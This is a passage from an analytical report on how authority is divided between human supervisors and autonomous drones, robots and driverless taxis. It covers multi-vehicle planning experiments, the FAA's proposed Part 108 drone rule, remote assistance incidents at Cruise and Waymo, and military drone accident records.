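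| Area searched | Up to 30% more with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds; no significant difference at 120 seconds |
| Targets found | Over 20% more at every interval, and up to 50% more |
| Keeping track of targets | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

People made no difference to performance on the last two tasks. The planner could already track targets between 79% and 99% of the time, and the armed drone followed a hostile target by a fixed rule until the operator approved the launch. Searching was different because it required judging where an undiscovered target might be and when to search an area again.

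These gains come from only nine of the 31 participants. The researchers excluded from this comparison the other 22, who did not consistently follow the instruction to look at a new plan when prompted. The nine had also performed significantly better than the rest, so the 50% describes what good operators can add, and an employer could not expect it from everyone with the same training. Cummings and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions were narrow.

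The comparison put the nine at a disadvantage in response time. The operator who always agreed usually responded in under half a second, faster than anyone who was reading the plans. The nine read the plans and changed about 30% of them, yet still found more targets than that operator did.

### How often the planner should propose a new plan

The planner could usually find a slightly better plan every ten seconds. The researchers withheld most of these plans to test how often people should be prompted to consider a new one. Among the nine, prompts every 30 seconds led to significantly less area searched and fewer targets found than prompts every 120 seconds. Prompts every 45 seconds did about as well as those every 120. The planner's own search also improved with longer intervals, probably because the vehicles had more spare time to search while other tasks waited for the next plan.

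In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) examined what went wrong for the others. Some ignored the prompts and requested new plans when they chose, often in quick succession, which increased their workload and left the vehicles performing below capacity. The nine who replanned when prompted were busy only 44% of the time on average, and their workload did not differ significantly between the three rates.

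The nine followed the software's prompts about when to look at a plan, but they rejected or altered nearly a third of the plans they saw, so the study doesn't show that operators should do whatever the software asks. It also can't show that ignoring the prompts caused the poor results, because participants chose for themselves whether to follow them. Someone whose mission was already going badly might have called for new plans more often.

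The two groups also had different backgrounds. People who played more video games tended to work with the planner. Those with military experience had more negative attitudes towards unmanned vehicles, and none of the nine had served in the military. A company choosing supervisors could not assume that experience of conventional operations would help.

A planner can also frustrate an operator by optimizing for the wrong goal. Clare, Cummings and colleagues, in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, used the same simulator but let people change the planner's goals. When participants could combine several goals, they understood the situation better, had more spare mental capacity, and rated their own performance and confidence highest, but their mission performance did not differ significantly.

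That result may partly reflect how researchers measure performance. Clare and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which six people planned drone missions with software. The plans scored best on mission time and target value when participants could not adjust the software's goals. Participants said afterwards that they had also considered risk, which the score left out. An operator who appears to be making a plan worse may therefore be improving it in a way the score does not measure.

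### Two hundred searchers and three ways to divide control

In the MIT missions, people could always decide whether to accept a plan. Hardin and Goodrich (2009), in *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, varied who could change how independently the vehicles worked. Participants at Brigham Young University supervised 200 simulated robots searching wilderness for five missing people. They also had to decide whether each object the robots found came from a missing person's backpack.

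The robots could search at three levels of independence. At the highest, they chose their own areas and swept them in widely spaced lines. At the middle level, they searched closely around a backpack item until someone found its owner. At the lowest, they swept an area the supervisor assigned and then waited for instructions.

Hardin and Goodrich tested adaptive, adjustable and mixed-initiative control. Under adaptive control, the supervisor only classified objects. Under mixed-initiative control, a robot carried out any assignment immediately, then chose its next area itself. A newly identified backpack item could also trigger a close search without a further order.

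The table gives results from the second of their two experiments, in which 18 people each completed four missions of up to ten minutes.

| | Robots only (adaptive) | Supervisor only (adjustable) | Either (mixed initiative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing people found | Fewest | Joint most | Joint most |
| Calculated probability of success | Lowest | Second | Highest, about 57% |
| Ground covered | Almost 90% | Below 55% | 63% |
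| Share of time robots stood idle | None | 18% | None |
| Simulator time steps to classify an object | 163 | 923 | 550 |

The robots covered the most ground when nobody could direct them, but much of it was unpromising. A supervisor could concentrate them where people were likely to be, but some then stood idle because the supervisor was busy or had not noticed they had finished. The mixed arrangement avoided this idle time and still let the supervisor direct the search. It also took less of the supervisor's time than adjustable control, which left more for classifying objects.

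The advantage over adjustable control is smaller than the ranking suggests, since the two arrangements did equally well at finding people. Hardin and Goodrich calculated the probability of success from where the robots went and what their sensors could detect. The first experiment, with 12 participants, also found no significant difference between the arrangements on the main measures. For the second, they slowed the robots and halved their chance of detecting things, partly so that a person's guidance would matter more. They acknowledge that this made the simulation less realistic.

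Still, shared control worked more smoothly here than in the Birmingham offices, where the operator and the software kept reversing each other's changes to who controlled a single robot. This is probably because the operator's orders took priority here. Mercier and colleagues would describe this as the robot having access and the operator having pre-emptability. Directing ten of the 200 robots also left 190 free to keep searching.

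The supervisors did not always use this authority well, and often wasted time by sending robots to distant areas when others were closer. Giving them a map of likely locations made no difference to most results, and Hardin and Goodrich suggest that poor assignments cancelled out the benefit of knowing where to look. A supervisor could have named the area and let the software choose the robots, as the MIT planner did.

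### What Part 108 says about people who do not fly

In civil aviation, this division of work has gone furthest with delivery drones. US companies have flown them beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) under individual waivers and exemptions. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, by the drone industry association AUVSI, calls this a patchwork that limits growth. On 7 August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a general rule, Part 108, to replace the waivers and exemptions.

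The FAA's proposal has two levels of approval. According to the agency's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*, a company with a limited fleet and lower-risk flights, including package deliveries, would need a permit, which the FAA could issue promptly. Higher-risk operations would need a certificate. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*, certificate holders would have heavier or faster aircraft or larger fleets, and would face a more rigorous review.

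Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025) describes two roles that would take over much of a pilot's work. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the company's overall safety, its compliance with the rules and the training of its staff. A flight coordinator would oversee individual flights. Neither would need an FAA pilot certificate.

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems instead of controlling the aircraft directly. A coordinator could order a drone to return to base, for example, but could not steer it around a tree with a joystick. In the terms used for the ground robot's wheel, the coordinator would have authority over the drone's task but no access to its flight controls, much like a Watchkeeper crew.

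None of this was in force at the start of December 2026. Congress had given the FAA until 7 December, 16 months after the proposal, to issue a final rule. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the rule was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, where it had been since 10 July. The public submitted more than a million comments on the proposal, and the final text may differ from it.

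### The safety case for removing manual control

The FAA argues that drone safety depends less on the pilot than it used to, and that this dependence will keep declining. The drone news site DroneXL (2025) quotes the agency as saying that the industry "has increasingly come to rely on technology rather than human interaction". On this view, a certificate based on flying ability would test a skill the job no longer uses.

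The size of the fleets supports this argument. An Amazon spokesperson said the company's drones make nearly 6,000 flights a day, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Drone Crashes On Garage After Delivering Shampoo, Draws FAA Probe* (2026). If each flight took ten minutes and the flights were spread evenly over 12 hours, about 83 drones would be in the air at any moment. Giving each one a pilot would require about 83 people on duty, most of whom would have nothing to do.

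Manual control also becomes less useful as the number of drones per person rises. Suppose each drone needs a minute of attention once in ten hours of flying. The formula then gives 36,000 ÷ 60 + 1 = 601 drones per person. If a thunderstorm makes 40 of them need a decision at once, the last will wait 39 minutes, and its battery may be flat by then. Each drone must therefore be able to divert or land safely without help, and once it can, manual control adds little in a storm. Driverless taxi companies have a similar problem with queues of requests.

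If supervisors cannot fly a drone manually, they cannot make piloting errors like those at Syracuse, where the pilot pulled the wrong lever, and Poole, where the police pilot cancelled the drone's return home by switching modes. Someone who took over suddenly after watching a dozen other aircraft would also make errors because of video delay.

A coordinator with only high-level commands can still prevent an accident, provided that one of the commands stops what the software is doing and the coordinator can tell when to use it. Watchkeeper crews had no manual control and lost two aircraft to a software fault. The abort key would have saved the second aircraft if its crew had known to press it.

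DLA Piper reports that industry groups and numerous operators objected that the proposed Part 108 would in effect rule out flights with a pilot directly in control. DroneXL published a proposal to keep most of the rule but add a category for low-risk flights, in which a certificated pilot would fly by hand or use a simple programmed route. That seems a reasonable addition, because the case for removing manual control rests mainly on one person supervising many aircraft, and it hardly applies to a company that inspects bridges or flies one drone at a time.

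### What pilots' groups object to

Several objections concern the coordinator's training more than manual control. The Pilot Institute, a flight school, pointed out that US airline dispatchers need a certificate and 200 hours of approved training, while the proposal sets no comparable test for coordinators. According to DroneXL, the school warned that companies could devise minimal courses of their own. The school wants coordinators to hold the existing drone pilot's certificate, with an extra rating for autonomous flights out of sight.

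The comparison with dispatchers is apt because a dispatcher is also responsible for flights without touching the controls. If that job needs a test, a coordinator's probably should too. The MIT experiments also suggest a need for testing, since 22 of 31 people did not work with the planner as instructed after half an hour of training. The experiments give less support to the Pilot Institute's remedy, because a certificate designed for people who fly one drone might not measure whether someone can judge a plan for 20 or notice which drone is in trouble.

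The transport unions' federation TTD objected more broadly that the proposal sets lower standards for managers, aircraft and pilots than those for conventional commercial aviation. It endorsed the comments of the Air Line Pilots Association. According to FLYING, that union and the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) fear that the proposal would raise the risk to traditional aircraft.

AOPA's main concern is right of way. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically would have to yield to a Part 108 drone. Ryan lists exceptions around airports and heliports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, the pilot of an old aeroplane without a transmitter would be responsible for spotting and avoiding a small drone.

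This is partly a dispute about human control. Pilots have traditionally shared the duty to look out for one another, but a drone has nobody on board to look, and its coordinator may be supervising several others. The drone must then detect traffic itself or rely on other aircraft to transmit their positions. AOPA accepts that electronic signals add a useful layer of safety but argues that they should not be the only way to keep aircraft apart or decide which has priority. The objection is strong, because a drone that relies on signals alone cannot detect an aircraft whose transmitter has failed. Returning to manual control would not solve this, because a remote pilot with a forward-facing camera might not see the other aircraft either.

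The FAA reopened the comment period in January 2026 to ask about right of way and electronic signals. Ryan adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between crewed and unmanned aircraft.

### The Amazon crash in Michigan

On Friday 20 November 2026, an Amazon delivery drone that had just delivered a bottle of shampoo came down on a garage roof in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit. According to the FAA's preliminary notice, quoted by Slashdot, it hit a fibre-optic cable and the garage during takeoff and became entangled in power lines. Carmody (2026) reported in *Drone crash-lands on Metro Detroit rooftop; federal regulators gathering information* that nobody on the ground was injured.

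The FAA has opened an investigation. The drone, an MK30, carried equipment for detecting and avoiding obstacles, but the equipment evidently did not keep it clear of a thin cable. Regulators were already investigating collisions in Arizona and Texas between delivery drones and a crane, another cable and an apartment building.

The FAA's notice does not describe what a human supervisor saw or did, so the crash is not yet evidence for or against manual control. A remote pilot might not have seen the cable on video, and a drone leaving a garden would reach it within seconds. A person would have had a better chance of preventing the crash before the flight, by checking the delivery spot for overhead lines and choosing another. Investigators would need to find out whether anyone was watching this takeoff, how many other drones that person was supervising, and whether any available command could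 have stopped the climb in time before they could determine whether the division of control contributed.

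## Driverless cars that ask remote staff for help

Driverless taxi companies, like drone delivery companies, want to avoid paying one person per vehicle. When a car encounters something its software can't interpret, such as an odd road closure, it contacts a person in an operations centre. In remote assistance, that person gives the car information or suggests a path while the car keeps driving itself. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes.

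### Who may do what

Most American companies allow only remote assistance. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey wrote to seven of them about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only give information or advice, and that its software acts on a suggestion only if it can do so safely. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox gave similar answers. In the terms used earlier for a ground robot, the car's software has a control guarantee over the steering, to which the remote assistant has no access.

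In an example Motional gave Markey, a car reaches a pick-up area with unusual traffic controls, stops, and sends a remote assistant its proposed plan. The assistant can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get round the blockage. The software checks the car's surroundings again before the car moves. Waymo described a car that waited to follow a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it.

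Tesla is the exception. Its remote staff can advise the car or change its path, and as a last resort they may drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a more limited tool for a car that has stopped in a lane of a fast road. Specially trained staff can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, they had used the tool only in training.

A car can still depend heavily on a remote assistant who cannot steer it. An assistant who reports that a road is open, for example, supplies information that the car will act on. Waymo told Markey that its software resolves the vast majority of the car's requests before an assistant answers. For some requests, though, the car stays put until an assistant replies, so the assistant can keep it from moving, even unintentionally, by not answering.

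### Staffing and delay

The table draws on the companies' letters and on later answers published in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The delays are one-way, between the car and the remote staff.

| Company | Where remote staff work | Reported delay | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms on average, 500 ms at worst | No |
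| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given | Up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Median 150 ms for US staff, 250 ms for staff abroad | No, apart from the 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | No |

Markey's office considers the longer delays a safety risk and cites the experiment by Neumeier and colleagues in which people drove worse with a 300 ms delay. Those people were steering, so the result is weak evidence about giving advice. Waymo says replies take "a matter of seconds" on average, and most of that must be the time a person takes to read the question and respond. An extra 100 ms of delay to reach staff in the Philippines hardly matters by comparison, especially if the car is standing still.

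Markey's office has a better argument about the assistants' qualifications. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and hold local driving licences, while the other companies require a US licence with few exceptions. Waymo replies that it trains these assistants in American road rules and gives the most complex tasks to a US-based team.

Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per person. An outsider would need to know how often the cars ask for help to judge whether that is enough, and all seven companies refused to tell Markey. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. But these are shares of all interactions, so they do not show that requests became rarer overall.

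### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it moved off with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

The software had detected a collision but classified it as an impact to the car's side. It was programmed to respond by pulling over out of traffic, which is sensible after a scrape with another car. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, found that a side camera had the woman's legs in view, but the software did not classify or track them. The car stopped for good only after its wheels began turning at different speeds.

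The car could pull over without anyone's permission, and remote staff had almost no time to prevent it. If the car gained speed steadily over the whole 6 metres, it dragged the person for about 3.5 seconds. In that time, an assistant would have had to open the connection, realise from unfamiliar camera views that someone was under the car, and send a command to stop. The best visual clue was a pair of legs in one side camera's view. A faster connection would have saved a fraction of a second.

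Remote staff could have helped only if the car had stayed still until someone looked. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision.

Waymo's letter to Markey describes a similar division of authority. After a collision, an alert should reach staff in about 100 ms, but the car "is designed to pull over with or without this confirmation" from staff. Waymo's software may be better than Cruise's at detecting a person beneath or beside the car, so a Waymo would not necessarily repeat the Cruise accident. Requiring the car to stop where it is after every bump could cause another crash if it were in a fast lane. A narrower rule would hold the car still if its software had detected a pedestrian just before the impact and could no longer locate that person.

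### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may cross, and waits for the reply.

Waymo gave its first explanation within days, in the blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). It said the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests and a backlog, so some cars had to wait. Waymo (2026) added the times in a later filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates driverless taxi services.

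| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From about noon | Traffic lights fail, but the cars have no notable trouble with them for some hours |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins returning cars to depots because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual level and replies slow down |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They had 1,593 stoppage events, which the CPUC defines as stops of at least two minutes by a car that cannot proceed without outside help. The figure counts stops, about two per car, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and other accounts reported it as more than 1,500 stalled cars. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve the car.

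Waymo mainly attributes the stops to the surge in requests, and the timing supports this. Traffic lights had been out for hours before many cars began to stall, and the trouble started when requests came in faster than staff could handle them. The share of stops caused by the surge cannot be calculated, because Waymo's filing does not give the number of requests, the number of assistants working that evening or the length of the waits. Waymo also points out that some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as congestion and erratic human drivers.

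### How a queue of questions grows

Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 requests an hour and each takes an assistant 30 seconds. That is 30,000 seconds of work, enough to occupy about 8 people. Ten times as many requests would occupy about 83.

With 70 assistants, the company could answer 8,400 requests an hour. If 10,000 arrived, the backlog would grow by 1,600 an hour. After 10 or 11 minutes, each new request would face a two-minute wait, long enough to count as a stoppage, and after an hour the wait would exceed 11 minutes. These figures are invented, and they are optimistic because they treat all 70 assistants as available for these requests, although Waymo's assistants serve several cities. They show how a system that has coped for hours can fail within minutes once demand exceeds what the staff can handle.

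A power cut affects many driverless cars at once, and the stalled cars can then make the problem worse. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Remote staff who answered requests in order of arrival might therefore help a blocked car before the one blocking it.

### What the stalled cars did to the city

City staff had trouble reaching Waymo during the outage. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the emergency management department called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. The SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. It also reports that people had to retrieve 63 cars by hand.

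At a hearing in January, Waymo's representative acknowledged "a small number of instances" in which cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company treated the number of stoppages as confidential at that hearing and disclosed it three weeks later.

At a city hearing in March, one supervisor objected to relying on assistants in the Philippines during an emergency. Waymo answered that their location had made no difference. The figures support this, since the distance adds only a tenth of a second to a wait of minutes. The number of assistants mattered more, and Waymo declined to say how many it would add.

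Waymo's technical changes reduce the need for extra staff. An alert now warns the company when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and staff can mark an area as blacked out. Cars there can then treat the lights as out of order without requesting confirmation, so one decision by a person can replace thousands of separate confirmations. But a mistake in marking the area would affect every car in it, and more cars will cross dark junctions with nobody checking.

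### A wrong answer about a school bus in Austin

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car stopped for one in Austin on 12 January 2026, then drove past it on a remote assistant's advice.

The bus was picking up children on a road with two lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The Waymo, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop, and nobody crashed.

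The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but the wrong answer very likely contributed, because the car had behaved correctly until it received the reply. Investigators have not explained why the assistant answered "No". The wording of the question may have contributed to the error, because it asked two things at once, and "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off.

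All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would not follow unsafe advice. His office argues, with some justification, that the Austin incident casts doubt on this. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way, but it is much harder for the car to reject an answer when it asked the question because its software was unsure. The road past the bus may well have been clear, in which case a check for obstacles would not have revealed the mistake.

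Markey's office also asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence or was working from delayed video. The lack of a licence seems an unlikely explanation because the assistant was in Michigan. The stop arms were out before the car sent its question and were still out when it passed, so even video delayed by a few hundred milliseconds should have shown them.

### The earlier bus incidents had a different cause

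Waymo's cars had begun passing school buses months before. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the company attributes this to the driving software and does not mention remote staff. The cars have a feature that keeps them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how they predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as obstructing the bus and drive on to clear the road.

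Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this fault and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The update stopped the cars from putting the flow of priority traffic ahead of waiting for a bus. The 12 January incident happened eight weeks after the update was completed, so the two cases need separate explanations. In the autumn the software itself decided to move off, whereas in January the car stayed stopped and asked remote staff for help.

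The update did not end the violations. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars into whether the remedy was adequate. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes an incident on 25 March. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports that Austin's schools recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's recorded six, and that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March.

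The NTSB has described a question to remote staff and a wrong answer only for 12 January, so it would be wrong to attribute all the later incidents to remote staff. To find out how common wrong answers are, investigators would need the record of each exchange, which Waymo says it keeps.

### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla started a driverless taxi service in Austin in June 2025. Remote staff there support the cars, and Tesla (2026) told California regulators that more staff in the Bay Area serve as backup. The remote staff normally help by talking to passengers, changing the route or moving the car slowly a short distance forwards or backwards.

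Tesla told Markey in a letter that its staff may drive a car remotely only when everything else has failed and the car is stationary or moving at no more than 2 mph. The car's software must grant access, and the system checks the connection and the car's condition before it accepts any commands. The remote driver therefore cannot take over without the software's permission. This protects against a hasty takeover, but it would be a drawback if the software had misjudged the situation and kept control.

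A good reason to allow some remote driving is that it can move a stuck car before a technician or firefighter reaches it. San Francisco's fire department says that Waymo's remote staff sometimes can't move a stalled car, so firefighters have to do it themselves. In a citywide emergency, though, cars would still soon be queuing for remote staff, because steering a car to the kerb takes much longer than answering its question.

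The speed limit reduces the danger of delay but does not remove it. With the 1.35 seconds of reaction time and delay from the earlier braking example, a car would travel about 6 metres at 10 mph before the brakes came on, and about 1.2 metres at 2 mph. The Cruise car never went above 7.7 mph while dragging the pedestrian, so 10 mph is fast enough to do serious harm.

Markey asked each company to list crashes and near misses in which remote staff had played a part. Motional replied that it had none. Tesla did not answer the question, so its letter neither confirms nor rules out a crash under remote driving. Tesla also gave no figures for delay, though delay matters most at Tesla because it is the only one of the companies whose remote staff steer the cars.

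### Remedies that work against each other

An obvious remedy for each problem tends to aggravate another.

| Problem | Obvious remedy | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The car acts without asking (Cruise) | Wait for a person after any collision | The car may block a fast lane, and every minor bump joins the queue |
| The cars ask too often (San Francisco) | Let them decide more for themselves | Nobody catches a wrong decision |
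| The car trusts a wrong answer (Austin) | Have a second person check it | The work doubles and waits grow |
| A person steers from afar (Tesla) | Forbid it | Stuck cars must wait for someone to reach them |

If every request in the earlier example needed two people, the surge would require about 167 assistants instead of 83. It would make more sense to reserve the second check for questions where a mistake could kill someone and a short wait does little harm. The Austin question was one of these, because waiting for the stop arms to fold would have delayed an empty car by about a minute. A pedestrian missing after a collision also justifies a pause. At a dark junction, waiting can itself be harmful, because the car may be blocking an ambulance.

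### What the safety figures leave out

Waymo reported to Markey that, over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. For San Francisco alone, the company puts the reduction at 88%. These are Waymo's own figures, and they cover its cars and remote staff working together, so they can't show how the cars would perform without help. They also don't apply to Tesla, which divides authority differently.

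Crash statistics would also miss most of the harm described here, so regulators need to count these incidents as well as crashes. The car that passed the bus in Austin hit nobody, nor does a stalled car that delays an ambulance by 40 minutes. An average over 127 million miles is a poor guide to how the cars perform in the few hours when a whole city's traffic lights fail. But these incidents do not outweigh the crash figures. Human drivers in Austin passed the same bus, and cars that avoid nine in ten serious crashes can do a good deal of harm at junctions before they become worse than the drivers they replace.

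### Rules on remote operation

Senator Edward J. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. NHTSA can investigate defects and oversee recalls, as it has with the school buses, and it collects crash reports. It has also set training and reporting requirements for one company, Zoox, which operates under a federal exemption that expressly permits remote guidance. Markey's office announced that he would introduce a bill covering where remote staff may work, what qualifications they need, how much delay is permitted and what companies must report.

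In 2023 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium published a voluntary best practice for remote assistance, which Aurora and Waymo say they follow. The certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo against it in 2025, visited one of Waymo's centres and confirmed that its staff were assisting cars and not driving them. In January 2026 the assistant in Austin gave the wrong answer. Such an audit can establish that a company trains its staff properly, but it can't guarantee that every answer will be right.

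California regulates remote operation more closely. In its driverless pilot programme, the CPUC requires companies to meet the state motor vehicle department's rules for remote operators, and Zoox cites a section of those rules on training. The CPUC also collects data on stoppages. A state law, AB 1777, gave companies until 1 July 2026 to set up a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds. That rule directly addresses the 53-minute hold, but it doesn't limit how long a car may wait for an answer from its own staff.

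After the power cut, Waymo argued that the CPUC did not need to address the event in its new rules, because the company had already identified improvements. Missy Cummings, who led the MIT experiments on supervising several vehicles, disagrees. She argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote operation. Her case is strong on disclosure at least, because outsiders can't tell whether a company has enough staff for a surge in requests without knowing how often its cars ask for help.

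Some services fall outside California's reporting rules. EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026) explains that Tesla's taxis in the state have human drivers who supervise the software, so the CPUC does not treat them as autonomous. Tesla therefore does not have to report when a taxi gets stuck or needs remote help.

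## What accident records and cited studies show about mission failure

Research on authority often assumes that conflicts between a robot and its operator are "likely to compromise the mission", as Tessier and Dehais put it. To show this, researchers would need to compare how often missions fail after an authority conflict with how often comparable missions fail without one.

### Where the claim comes from

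Tessier and Dehais cite two works for the claim. One is a 2008 review by Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, *Humans: Still Vital After All These Years of Automation*, which covers three decades of experiments on how people work with automation. Parasuraman and Wickens discuss how much of a task to automate, how missed hazards and false alarms affect people's trust in a warning system, and when automation should adapt to circumstances. They conclude that automating analysis and decisions has drawbacks as well as benefits, and they leave open whether the operator or the system should control when automation adapts. The review is about human performance in general and does not compare missions with and without an authority conflict.

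Later research supports part of their argument. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* describes a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, who found that more automation reduces workload and improves routine performance, but leaves people less aware of the situation and worse at taking over when the automation fails. In this way, a poor division of work can lead to failure without any conflict over control.

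People can also agree with a machine too readily. In their 2010 review of supervisory control, Chen and colleagues summarise an experiment in which participants used an automated aid that occasionally misdiagnosed faults. About half of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis.

The other work is *Flexible authority allocation in unmanned aerial vehicles* (van Ginkel, de Vries and colleagues, 2006), a five-page conference paper. *Operator Support for Time-Critical Situations* (de Vries, Koeners and colleagues, 2006), a longer paper by the same four researchers and a fifth, tested the effect of authority directly in two experiments. The researchers built a ground control station with software that warned of other aircraft and of terrain, and that could also act on its own warnings. Varying how much authority the software had made no significant difference to the operators' performance or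 to their awareness of the situation.

The displays seem to have mattered more. In the first experiment, participants usually spotted a coming conflict with terrain or other traffic in time, but often chose a solution that led straight to another one. They also intervened when the aircraft was safe. The researchers then redesigned the displays, and in the second experiment participants made only one unnecessary intervention and caused no new conflicts.

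These experiments do not support the claim that authority conflicts are likely to ruin a mission, but authority may still matter. De Vries and colleagues suggest that operators mostly stepped in early, while the automatic functions were designed to act at the last moment, so the software may rarely have used its authority.

Tessier and Dehais also cite research on crewed aircraft showing that pilots surprised by an autopilot have crashed aeroplanes that were fit to fly, because they kept working on a minor problem and ignored the alarms. They add that French accident investigators attributed more than 40% of casualties in light-aircraft crashes to attentional tunnelling. That figure does not measure authority conflicts, because a pilot can fixate on a runway or a map without any conflict with a machine. In Tessier and Dehais's own experiment, 9 of 13 operators kept steering against the robot,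 but no robot was lost.

Together, these sources make it plausible that a conflict can cause a mission to fail, but they don't show that failure is likely, because none of them measured how often conflicts lead to it.

### What Williams counted in US military accidents

Williams (2004), in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, collected accident records from the US Army, Navy and Air Force for the Federal Aviation Administration. The Army accidents occurred between March 1989 and April 2004, the Navy's between 1986 and 2002, and the Air Force's between December 1999 and December 2003.

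Williams coded the accidents in two steps. He first assigned each one to one or more categories: human factors, maintenance, aircraft failure or unknown, with extra categories for some aircraft. He then divided the human-factors accidents by the type of problem, such as poor alarms, poor displays or a crew's failure to follow procedure. He relied on the causes stated in the reports, the opinions of safety centre staff and his own judgment.

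| Aircraft | Accidents | Involving human factors | Involving aircraft failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter (Army) | 32 | 15 (47%) | 16 (50%) |
| Shadow (Army) | 24 | 5 (21%) | 10 (42%), plus 6 (25%) from the automatic landing system |
| Pioneer (Navy and Marines) | 239 | 68 (28%) | 156 (65%) |
| Predator (Air Force) | 12 | 8 (67%) | 5 (42%) |
| Global Hawk (Air Force) | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Williams did not combine the fleets' figures, because their controls were so different. A combined figure would mostly describe the Pioneer, which had more than three-quarters of the accidents.

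A pilot standing beside the runway landed the Hunter and the Pioneer with a controller like those used for model aircraft. When the aircraft flew towards the pilot, left and right were reversed from the pilot's viewpoint. Landing errors by these pilots accounted for 7 of the Hunter's 15 human-factors accidents and 46 of the Pioneer's 68.

The Shadow landed itself, which removed that kind of error, but its landing system failed in a quarter of its accidents. Williams gives no accident rates per landing or per flight hour, so readers cannot tell from his figures whether people or software landed these aircraft more safely.

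He also gives no separate share for lost links. A link failure caused by a broken part could be counted as an aircraft failure, and an unexplained one might be counted as "unknown".

### Authority problems under other names

Williams had one category that concerned authority, "pilot-in-command", which covered cases in which other people in the area overruled the pilot controlling the aircraft. He found one such case among the Hunter accidents and two among the Shadow accidents. He had no category for disputes between a person and the aircraft's software, or for badly designed handovers.

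Some of his other cases do involve the division of control. On one Hunter flight, a ground crew member had switched off the autopilot, and the display did not show whether it was on. The pilot, who normally flew with the autopilot on, did not notice. Williams classed this as a display problem, but the pilot was also mistaken about whether the autopilot was flying the aircraft.

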